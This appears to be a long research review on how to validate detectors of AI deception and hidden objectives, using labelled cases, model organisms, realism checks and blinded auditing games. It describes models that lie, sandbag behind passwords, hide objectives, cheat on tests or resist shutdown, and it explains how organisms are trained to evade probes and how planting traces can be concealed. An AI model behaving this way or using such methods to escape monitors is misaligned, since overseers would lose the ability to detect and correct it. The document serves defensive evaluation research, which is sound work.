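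- In **Secret Side Constraint**, a model obeys instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing of any such instructions. Its obedience to new encrypted instructions shows that it can read them. This is strong evidence that the denial is false and that the model has the information to know it.
- In **Harm Pressure**, which Wang and colleagues rebuilt with their own questions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers correctly when someone asks neutrally and incorrectly when the prompt implies a harmful purpose. A user's wish to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password is unlikely to change what Claude believes about Wi-Fi. But the researchers kept only questions on which the answer changed, and some answers may have changed because Claude was unsure.
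- In **Password Lock**, they trained Claude to imitate a weaker model on mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. When they had the model continue the conversation as the user, it admitted that the wrong solutions were wrong 77% of the time, but it also "admitted" this of 40% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues call their evidence for this setting significant but not definitive.

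In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested Marks's view more strictly. They surveyed seven families of model organisms and found, for most, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also describe a circularity, which is that researchers can prove a model believes the opposite of what it says only by detecting the lie in some setting. A set of proven lies therefore leaves out any lie that nobody can detect in any setting, so a detector's score on the set will tend to be too high.

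Asking the model is not a reliable way to label a case. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, concealment and gaming of evaluations. It confessed on 17–27% of the questions, depending on the dataset, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

Marks's optimism seems justified for facts about the world that a model states consistently in neutral settings, and for information that it visibly uses. It is much less justified for a model's goals or the reasons behind its answers. A team that labels lies should also limit its transfer claim to lies, because a detector that is highly sensitive to lies may still miss a model that deceives people by careful omission.

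### Two reporters that agree on every labelled case

Even when the fact is simple, people may be able to label only the easy cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People approve plans if the predicted video looks good. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond. To predict this video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. This is latent knowledge, information that a model has but does not report.

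Suppose researchers add a second part, called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. They want what Christiano and colleagues call a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. But they might get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

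| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief visibly takes it | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The two reporters give the same answers on every case that people can label correctly, so training on those cases doesn't favour the translator. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly, and they don't claim that a simulator is the likely result. However, the labelled cases can't be used to check whether a trained reporter answers the hard questions honestly.

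In validation, a finished detector can also score perfectly on cases that people labelled with confidence, yet fail completely on the cases for which they need it. A team can learn a little more by hiding evidence from the labellers. For example, it could train the reporter on labels from people who see one camera, and keep the recording from a second camera for the test. This would expose a reporter that simulates a person watching the first camera, but if some thefts don't show up on either camera, it would not expose one that simulates a person watching both.

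Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator can ignore most of it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what the predictor knows.

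### How to grade a source of labels

At the FAR.AI workshop, participants agreed almost unanimously that anyone presenting a deception detector should say how they established the ground truth. The team also has to ask how independent its labels are of its detector, because a label that shares the detector's mistakes will hide them. It can grade each source of labels by answering four questions:

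1. Did anyone see the detector's output before assigning the label? If so, the label is unusable for testing that detector.
2. Does the label come from the same evidence that the detector reads?
3. Could one cause, such as a confusing prompt, make both wrong on the same cases?
4. Does the label establish that a statement was false, that the model knew it, or that the model meant to mislead someone?

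A source gets an A if the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both no, a B if one is yes, and a C if both are. The answer to question 4 doesn't affect the grade, but it limits what the team can claim. The grades below are typical but depend on the detector.

| Source of labels | What it can establish | Usual grade | Detector that lowers the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical record of actions | A report about an action was false | A | A monitor that reads the same log |
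| Training record | Training included the information or rewarded the behaviour | A | A classifier trained on the same examples |
| Contradiction between contexts | The model answers differently elsewhere | B | One that questions the model again under the same pressure |
| Stated reasoning | The model wrote down the fact or the plan | B | A monitor that reads the reasoning |
| Judge model | Another model considers the reply deceptive | C | The same judge, used as the detector |

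**Physical records** give the best labels, provided the researchers also check what information the model had at the time. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, labels a report as falsification only if it explicitly claims something that the execution record contradicts. It also accounts for when the model received the information, so if a model runs code at turn 5, the result can't show that the model had that information before turn 6. *DecepEval* (2026) requires that the agent received the true information and that its report could mislead its reader. The labeller must also rule out ordinary error and tool failure. This is the hardest condition to check, because an agent can receive the right information and still misreport it by mistake.

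Both benchmarks use a language model to compare the report with the record, so they still have some of the weaknesses of a model judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) reduces this risk by splitting the decision into 15 yes-or-no facts and showing the model only the part of the record relevant to each. *The Point of No Return* (2026) avoids using a judge for its main labels by building five environments in which the researchers know all the relevant facts. In one, a model playing a job candidate is labelled deceptive if it claims a better outside offer than it has, which a program can check. Nobody tells the models to deceive, but they may still regard the negotiation as a game, so the label shows that a model made a false claim but not whether it was role-playing.

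**A training record** is usually independent of the detector, but it shows what developers tried to teach the model, not what it learned. With Password Lock, researchers know they trained the model to do worse without a password, but they are unsure whether it knows its answers are wrong.

**A contradiction between contexts** is better evidence if the researchers repeat each question several times, so that they can tell a change of answer from random variation. It is also better if the model shows its knowledge under the same pressure, for example by acting on that knowledge. The censored models studied by Casademunt and colleagues show it by occasionally answering the same sensitive questions correctly.

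**Stated reasoning** can hide deception or suggest it where there was none. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) collected 20,428 cases in which models in economic games announced one action and took another. GPT-5.1 read the reasoning in each case and rated the model's awareness of deception from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the reasoning never mentions the announcement, but the model may still have remembered it. A mention of game theory is enough for a 5, although a model can reason about other players without meaning to deceive them. Some providers also filter the reasoning before releasing it, so a thought missing from the released version may have been in the original.

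Labelling cases by a model's stated reasoning favours detectors that read that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to lie and used the models' reasoning to verify what they believed. A judge that read the reasoning reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, while three detectors that used activations or output probabilities reached between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly, so chance is 0.5. Cooney and colleagues say that their verification method favours the judge almost by construction.

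**A judge model** is the least independent source of labels if the detector is another language model reading the same transcript. Smith and colleagues compared MASK's labels with those of a judge that read whole transcripts, and found low agreement. In one case, an assistant at a church admitted that the staff knew about rodents but made up reassuring details. MASK checks only whether the reply contradicts one chosen statement, so it labelled the reply honest, while the judge labelled it a lie. When Smith and colleagues read such transcripts, they often agreed with the judge. But if they used the judge's decisions as ground truth, the same judge would score 100% as a detector by definition.

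### A dataset in which a quarter of the labels changed

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the labelling method can matter. Working with Anthropic researchers, the team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, using 12 kinds of situation that tempt a model to lie. They asked each question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief, then asked again under pressure and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with the correct information in front of it, about 25% of the labels changed.

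Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. A hint about the user's opinion can change a model's answer at random, either towards that opinion or away from it. The original method counted every change towards the user's opinion as a lie. A variant called self-sycophancy tests whether a model judges text differently when the text appears to be its own, and 46% of the labels for this variant were unstable.

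The new labels may be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 because its labels agreed best with those of a human annotator, who labelled only about ten examples in each of seven categories. GPT-5 matched her on 60% of the examples from games and 100% of those about sycophancy, but even ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. The seven categories did not include self-sycophancy. The researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

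This makes their main result harder to interpret. They trained detectors on some kinds of lie and measured the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply. The AUROC was 0.95 for the kinds of lie in the training data and only 0.70–0.75 for others. Hopkins and colleagues offer two explanations, and their data do not distinguish between them. The detectors may have failed to learn what lies have in common, or playing a press officer may change what a model believes about a product recall. In the second case, some of the "lies" were sincere, and the detectors learned to recognise a change of context.

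### What wrong labels do to the measured rates

Even random label errors can make a good detector look poor. Suppose a detector's true sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. The labels are wrong for 10% of deceptive conversations and 10% of honest ones, independently of the detector's errors. The table shows what a team would measure in 1,000 conversations.

| | 500 deceptive conversations | 100 deceptive conversations |
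|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and labelled deceptive | 450 | 90 |
| Honest but labelled deceptive | 50 | 90 |
| Flags among those labelled deceptive | 405 + 2.5 | 81 + 4.5 |
| Measured sensitivity | 407.5 / 500 = 81.5% | 85.5 / 180 = 47.5% |

The general formula is:

measured sensitivity = *q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × false-positive rate

Here *q* is the share of "deceptive" labels that are correct. It is 90% when half the conversations are deceptive and 50% when one in ten is. A team that measured 81.5% on a balanced testbed and 47.5% on the target system would probably conclude that its detector had failed to transfer, even though it had worked equally well on both.

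When deception is rare, the team should therefore be strict about what it labels deceptive. Suppose 10% of conversations are deceptive. If the team mislabels 1% of honest conversations as deceptive instead of 10%, the measured sensitivity rises from 47.5% to about 82%. The team can leave doubtful cases unlabelled, as long as it reports how many there are. *AgentDecept*, for example, counts uncertain verdicts separately from honest ones.

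Label errors that match the detector's errors are more dangerous because they make the detector look better than it is. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 conversations and writes down its plan in 40 of them. The detector catches those 40 and six of the other 60. If the team takes its labels from the written reasoning, it counts only the 40 as deceptive and measures a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 46%.

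These labels can also make the worse of two detectors look better. A detector that caught all 100 deceptions would have the same measured sensitivity of 100%, but the team would count 60 false alarms for it, compared with six for the worse detector. More labels from the same source would not correct this. The team would have to check a random sample of the conversations labelled honest against a different source, such as records of what the model did.

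### Real cases come to light when concealment fails

The real deceptions that people can label are mostly those the model hid badly. It wrote down its plan, contradicted itself or left a log that didn't match its report. If poorly hidden deceptions are also easier for the detector to catch, the labelled cases will overstate the detector's sensitivity, even if every label is correct.

Suppose that a model deceives its users 1,000 times, carelessly in 500 cases and carefully in the other 500. The detector catches 90% of the careless deceptions and 20% of the careful ones, so its true sensitivity is 55%. Investigators who don't use the detector find 45 of the careless cases and five of the careful ones. We would expect the detector to catch 41.5 of these 50 cases, or 83%.

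If the investigators knew these discovery rates, they could correct the estimate by giving each careful case nine times as much weight. They usually don't know the rates, because they would need to know how many deceptions they had missed. A random sample helps when they can settle every case in it from a record, such as the coding assistant's test logs. When deceptions leave no such record, a random sample will still include them, and the labellers will mark them as honest.

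The team can still look for signs of the problem by recording how each confirmed case was found and comparing the detector's sensitivity on cases that took minutes to confirm with its sensitivity on cases that took weeks. If the detector catches 18 of 20 easy cases and 4 of 10 difficult ones, its overall sensitivity of 73% is probably higher than its sensitivity on cases that nobody has found. Similar results on both groups would be mildly reassuring, but even the difficult group contains only deceptions that somebody uncovered.

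## Checking the testbed for marks left by planting

A team with few confirmed cases from its target system can still use its testbed to check whether its detector responds to the hidden property or to a side effect of planting it. The team needs no labels from the target for this, because it made the model organisms itself and can change them.

Suppose a team has an auditing tool that judges whether a model has a hidden behaviour. The team trains 20 model organisms on invented documents to plant such behaviours, and the tool flags 18 of them but only one of 20 untreated models. The team then trains 20 more models on the same number of invented documents, but these describe an assistant with no hidden behaviour. If the tool flags 15 of these 20 harmless models, it is mostly detecting training on invented documents.

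The team can also keep the behaviour and remove the side effect of planting. Suppose the tool then finds only 7 of the 20 organisms. If the model awaiting release has had no training of this kind, the team should expect a sensitivity closer to 35% than to 90%. They can therefore reject a claim that sensitivity stays above 70% without labelling any real cases. The tool might still do well on the target if real hidden behaviours are easier to find for some other reason, but the testbed gives the team no reason to expect this.

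A mark is grounds for rejecting the claim only if the detector relies on it and the target lacks it. For example, odd phrases in a model's replies don't affect a detector that reads only a log of actions.

### Did the planting work?

The team should first check that the organism has the planted property, since otherwise its labels are wrong. They can check for a behaviour by counting how often it appears in the model's replies. A belief is harder to verify because the model can repeat a claim without relying on it anywhere else.

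Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply Llama 3.3 70B Instruct came to believe 24 false claims, which they planted one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They looked for three signs of belief:

- **The model uses the claim elsewhere.** They asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
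- **The claim survives a challenge.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.
- **The model represents the claim as true.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones. They then checked how it classified the planted claim.

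The researchers compared three ways of planting a claim. When they put it in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Editing the model's weights directly rarely produced a coherent belief. Synthetic document fine-tuning worked best, and most of the beliefs it produced survived both the instruction to reconsider and the debate.

The exceptions were claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as false. A team testing a lie detector should leave such a model out, because the team can't tell whether the model is lying when it states the law.

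In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe recognised most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

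The 20 true claims serve the same purpose as the harmless models in the example above. A probe that labeled every planted claim false would get them wrong, so the probe had to rely on some difference other than planting. When the researchers left out the true claims, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, probably because it could then use general signs of synthetic training. A team that had never planted true claims would have overestimated its probe.

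Even the stricter probe might not be detecting disbelief. The researchers found that it responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

A team can improve its chances by choosing claims the model already finds fairly plausible. The probability the untreated model gave to the false answer predicted most measures of later belief fairly well (r² of about 0.6). The team should still test every organism, because small changes in method can matter. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant that trains on only 200 to 500 documents per claim, each placed after a prompt containing the claim. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but they held up less well against several turns of push-back than beliefs from ordinary synthetic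 document fine-tuning.

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, so their results don't show that researchers can plant goals or values equally well. To show that it has planted a goal, the team needs evidence like Anthropic's finding that its model exploited five held-out biases it hadn't been trained to exploit.

### Did the planting leave marks?

Fine-tuning on a single subject can change how a model processes text about everything else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this with a simple method:

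1. They gave the original model and the fine-tuned one 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words, they recorded the activations in a middle layer of both models. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples.
3. They inserted this average difference into a model and looked at which words the model then predicted. They also amplified it and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while that model answered ordinary requests.

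The difference on unrelated text revealed more about the model's special subject than it should have if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles that subject. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted words were relevant to the subject, depending on the type of organism and the model. When the researchers added the amplified difference to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about making money from high-growth stocks.

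The researchers then measured how much this helps an auditor. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. Twenty had learned false facts, and the others included some that gave bad advice and some that hid a secret word. Another agent could question the models but had no information about their activations.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the broad subject | Found specific details |
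|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did better without asking any questions than the other agent did with 50. This doesn't show that the method will find hidden objectives in production models, because other kinds of fine-tuning may not leave the same marks. To test this, Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and found no clear marks of the same kind. However, they didn't have the developers' real training data, so they used a public dataset to judge what counted as relevant. Models that other researchers had adapted to wider fields, such as biomedical images, showed only weak marks.

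Whether a target system has the mark therefore depends on how its developer trained it. If a hidden goal arose during broad training, an auditor probably can't count on the mark to find it. But if a supplier planted a secret loyalty in a short final round of narrow training, the mark may well be there. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared ten of their organisms with versions of the same models from before chat training, even though the differences then included all the changes from chat training.

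Minder and colleagues think the mark is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by always giving baking-related words a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the same part of the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the mark is overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but replacing activations in other directions also disrupted that model.

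Mixing in unrelated web text mostly removed the mark. With one ordinary document for every invented one, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, where 2 means finding only the broad subject. Even one ordinary document for every ten invented ones helped a lot. However, mixing also weakened the planted belief in the smallest Llama model. A team that uses this remedy has to test the belief again, because the remedy may have weakened the belief instead of hiding it better.

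Marks can also show up in conversation. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model brought up Relyvrio. Some models could also name the subject of their fine-tuning when the researchers told them that they had recently learned something false. They named the same subject about as often when the researchers told them that they had learned something true, so naming it doesn't show that they recognized the claim as false. Fine-tuning had just made the subject more likely to come up.

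Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by adding ordinary web text and starting each invented document with a fixed tag. They did not train the model to produce the tag, so it learned to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present. This almost eliminated the model's ability to name what it had learned, without weakening the belief much. But they also found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted one, because the invented documents had described their claims as surprising and the models had picked this up. An auditor's success with this question therefore reflects how the documents were written, and there is no reason to expect a real model to describe its hidden beliefs in the same way.

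### Is the rest of the model intact?

A detector might also respond to general damage. If training a model to conceal something also ruins its reasoning, a tool that picks up broken reasoning will seem to detect concealment. Arcadia Alignment looked for such damage in AuditBench's models and two other collections, one trained to play characters and the other trained on harmful advice. It compared each model with its untreated version on general knowledge, instruction-following, needless refusals and prediction of web text. It also measured how consistent each model's preferences were.

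Most organisms kept nearly all their general knowledge, but none came close to its untreated version across the whole set of tests. They followed instructions less well, and almost all had much less consistent preferences. One AuditBench model that defers to users was based on Qwen 3 14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The untreated model formatted this reasoning correctly every time, but the organism did so only 56% of the time, sometimes filling the space with stray Russian or Chinese words.

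The note also gives more detail on the PRISM-4 leaks described earlier, which appeared in 15.2% of the Qwen models' completions. The researchers examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% to be complete non-sequiturs. For example, when asked what had inspired the author to write "this book", a model with a hidden habit of flattery replied that it was PRISM-4's tendency to offer personal praise. About half the non-sequiturs stated the hidden behaviour as an established fact in this way.

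Together these figures imply that about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt. If the leaks were independent and equally common in every model, an auditor who collected 50 completions would have about a 79% chance of seeing at least one leak, even without understanding anything about hidden goals.

Several commenters disputed the wider claim of damage. One of AuditBench's makers said the team had trained its models without reasoning and had made a new conversation format for Qwen that left it out, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another commenter had seen similar damage after training a different Qwen model without reasoning, which supports this explanation.

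A third commenter found most of the evidence weak. The loss of general knowledge was very small, and a chat model may predict web text badly even if nothing is wrong with it. One would also expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. He thought the organisms were about as good at being assistants as one would expect, but that their planted habits were too conspicuous for a test of auditing methods.

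These objections are persuasive about general damage, but they don't refute the evidence of leaks, and the third commenter accepts that conspicuous habits are a problem for auditing. The 15.2% figure should not be applied to the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results, which need their own count. A team can make one with little effort by giving its model organism a few thousand unrelated prompts and searching the replies for names that occur only in the invented documents.

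### Is the test situation believable?

Even when a model is intact and its property is well hidden, the situation it is placed in can look staged. The model may then behave differently because it recognises a test, or play along without meaning to deceive anyone. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied this problem in Petri, an automated auditor that invents a situation and plays both the user and the computer system in it.

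They measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one. A judge that could not tell the transcripts apart would give a rate of 50%. This method requires transcripts from real use, but nobody has to label them as honest or deceptive.

In five audit scenarios, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug and told it not to change the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The researchers ran each scenario ten times and compared the transcripts with 25 from Kissane's use of Claude Code. The win rate was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build on. The judge was also then much less likely to say that an audit looked "too clean".

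At a rate of 32.8%, the judge was still right about two-thirds of the time. The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the tests, but this doesn't show that realism is unimportant. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, though the error bars were wide.

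Real code also can't make an implausible event believable. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 received alerts that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%. Real conversations can seem implausible too. The judge was more suspicious of real users' harmful requests than of their ordinary ones. A team should therefore compare a test about harmful requests with real harmful requests, or it may mistake an unusual subject for a badly built test.

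The coding-assistant team from the opening example has another reason to measure realism. All its conversations, deceptive and honest, come from one model organism, so a mark shared by all of them can't help the detector tell them apart. But if the deceptive conversations come from staged emergencies and the honest ones from routine coding, the detector can score well just by recognising an emergency. The team should calculate the win rate separately for each group. If honest conversations fool the judge 40% of the time and deceptive ones only 5%, the team should rebuild the deceptive ones before trusting the detector's 90% sensitivity.

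### The argument from harder cases

Researchers sometimes accept that their organisms are artificial but say that this makes the test stricter. In full, the argument is:

1. The organism hides the property better than any real model would.
2. The method finds the property in the organism.
3. Therefore the method will find it in a real model.

This argument depends on why researchers built the organism, and only worst-case organisms are meant to support it. Ward's *Three types of model organism* separates these, such as a password-locked model that hides its abilities, from constructed and natural organisms. Researchers train constructed organisms directly to have a property they worry about, such as scheming, in order to learn how such a model would behave. Natural organisms show how a failure could arise in realistic training, as when a model becomes broadly misaligned after narrow training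 on harmful data. They may be a better guide to what the real property looks like, but nobody has tried to make them especially hard to detect.

The problem is the claim that the organism hides better, because how hard a property is to find depends on the method. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the agent that could only ask questions found the broad subject in 39% of the organisms, while the one with activation differences found it in 91% of the same organisms. Training a model never to disclose a property makes that property harder to find by questioning, but it may remain easy to find in the model's internals. Questioning could also reveal a goal that a given probe can't detect.

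An organism can even be hard for one kind of question and easy for another, as the leaks from AuditBench's Qwen models showed. The argument therefore has to say that the organism is harder *for the method under test*. Once the team has grounds for saying whether it is harder or easier, it can read the results as follows:

| For this method, the organism is | The method finds the property | The method misses the property |
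|---|---|---|
| Harder than a real case | Evidence that it will work on real cases | Little evidence either way |
| Easier than a real case | Little evidence either way | Evidence that it will fail on real cases |

If the team doesn't know which row it is in, neither result shows much. One commenter on Ward's post said it was bad security thinking to hope that organisms are harder than real models. He argued that an organism can prove that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. The team therefore needs a good reason to believe that the organism is harder, as Ward accepts.

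Training the organism against one particular detection method can give a team reason to think the organism is harder for that method to catch than a production model. Suppose the detector is a probe, and a second group penalises the organism whenever the probe flags it, until the probe catches only 10% of its deceptions. The team then builds a new probe of the same type, without using any examples from this organism, and catches 80%. If the developer never used probes in training the production model, that model has had no comparable pressure to evade them, so it would be reasonable to think that the organism is harder for this type of probe to catch than a production model of similar ability.

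This is a much weaker claim than that it is harder than *any* real model. A more capable model might represent its deception in a way the second group never thought of, and the group might also have done its job badly. The team would have to check that the organism still deceives, since a model can evade a deception detector by becoming honest. Even if everything goes well, the result is only about sensitivity. The probe could catch every deception and still flag too many honest conversations on the target to be usable.

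### What a pass means

Suppose the organism passes every check. The planted belief survives a challenge, the team finds nothing in the activation differences, the model never mentions its invented documents, and the judge can't tell the test conversations from real ones. If the detector still catches 85 of 100 deceptions, the team can rule out that it relied on one of these known marks. This removes one reason to doubt the team's transfer claim, but the 85% still measures sensitivity to planted deception, and the detector may respond quite differently to real deception.

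Planting may also leave marks that nobody has looked for. Minder and colleagues found theirs by comparing activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, where few people would have expected to find anything. After mostly removing it, they wrote that they could not rule out further problems.

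## Running a blinded auditing game

Even a testbed without any marks can mislead investigators who know what it contains. Suppose a researcher knows that a model slips chocolate into recipes. She asks it for recipes, tries several tools until one picks up something about chocolate, and stops. She may honestly report that this tool exposes hidden behaviour. But an auditor who didn't know the answer might have missed the behaviour by asking about tax law, picking a different tool or giving up sooner.

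In a blinded auditing game, a group usually called the red team plants a hidden property in a model, and the investigators, or blue team, try to find it. The investigators don't have the advantage of knowing the answer, so they have to choose their tools, their prompts and when to stop much as they would in a real audit. Blinding does not make the model with the planted property more like a real AI system.

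### Anthropic's game with four teams

The later games described here build on one that Anthropic ran with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red team gave the model the objective of pleasing reward models and confirmed this objective with the five held-out biases. At first the model readily disclosed its aim of getting high scores, so the red team also trained it never to give this as the reason for its behaviour. Four teams then investigated the model, three with a sample of its training data and one without.

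After a period of free investigation, the red team told the investigators about one of the 52 odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, the investigators had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list the 52 biases.

Every team knew that something was wrong with the model, so the game tested diagnosis more than detection. Because no team had to judge a model without a problem, the game did not penalize investigators who would suspect any model.

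The investigators learned a good deal just by talking to the model. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started a reply for it with text that read like private notes on what to leave out, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should not mention reward models. But the three winning teams succeeded by finding the training documents about the biases. They could then read the full list in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

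One researcher on the fastest team found these documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. Anthropic later found that it worked equally well to skip the autoencoder and search the training data for documents close in meaning to the same sentence.

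The autoencoder could still help trace a behavior to its cause, which the search could not. If an auditor starts from an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, the search returns more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model biases, and Anthropic showed that these caused the model to add the chocolate by switching them on and off. The blinded game had shown that the team could find the documents without knowing the answer, but only these further experiments showed which part of its method was responsible.

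### What three successes in four can show

If the four teams were a random sample of similar teams, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the share of such teams that would solve this model. But only three of the teams had training data. All three succeeded, which gives an interval of 29% to 100% for teams with that access.

Anthropic calls access to the data crucial. The way the winners worked supports this, since their breakthrough was finding the documents. The score alone does not, because if exactly one of four equally able teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

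None of these intervals applies to other models. More teams would narrow them, but the sample would still contain only one model.

Results may not carry over even to a deliberate copy. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using the same invented documents but a simpler method for the later training. Having the original model write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about its biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of a misbehaving assistant did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the replica, so an auditor who relied on these two techniques would have learned almost nothing about its biases.

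### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at AISI that included models with no sandbagging to find. A model is *sandbagging* when it conceals what it can do. For example, if a model does badly on purpose in a test of hacking ability, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger that only the red team knew. On at least one test, a sandbagger had to score ten percentage points higher with the trigger than without it, which showed that it had the ability. The other three models were benign and could not have lost more than five points on any test in the game. Some models of both kinds also had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing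 double negatives, so that the blue team couldn't win just by noticing signs of fine-tuning.

The blue team, also three or four people, could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that it knew to be benign. It could not compare the five models with each other, because the red team's models might share similarities that someone auditing a single real model could not see. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

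In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It rated all three benign models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and it recommended one of the sandbaggers, code-named Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. It correctly identified the other sandbagger, Oak, but this was partly luck. It was most suspicious of Oak's answers to general reasoning questions (92%), where Oak was not sandbagging, and less suspicious of its answers to hacking challenges (75%), where it was.

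In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours with the same models and was allowed to train them. Nobody had told the team how it did in the first phase. It now correctly flagged Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it missed Oak and still flagged the other two benign models, so it classified two of the five models correctly.

| Method | Sandbaggers | Benign models |
|---|---|---|
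| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised moderate suspicion of Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Cedar improved less than some benign models | Scores often rose, even with irrelevant prompts |
| Deception probes | Clearly higher scores for Cedar, no use on Oak | False alarms set off by the quirks |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance | Sometimes raised scores by ten points or more |
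| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar, which sandbagged widely, but not on Oak | Also improved the reference model |
| Training not to refuse requests | No improvement | No improvement |

The probes were probably the best method of the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them. Training on a correct answer was the most useful method overall. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that both require deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

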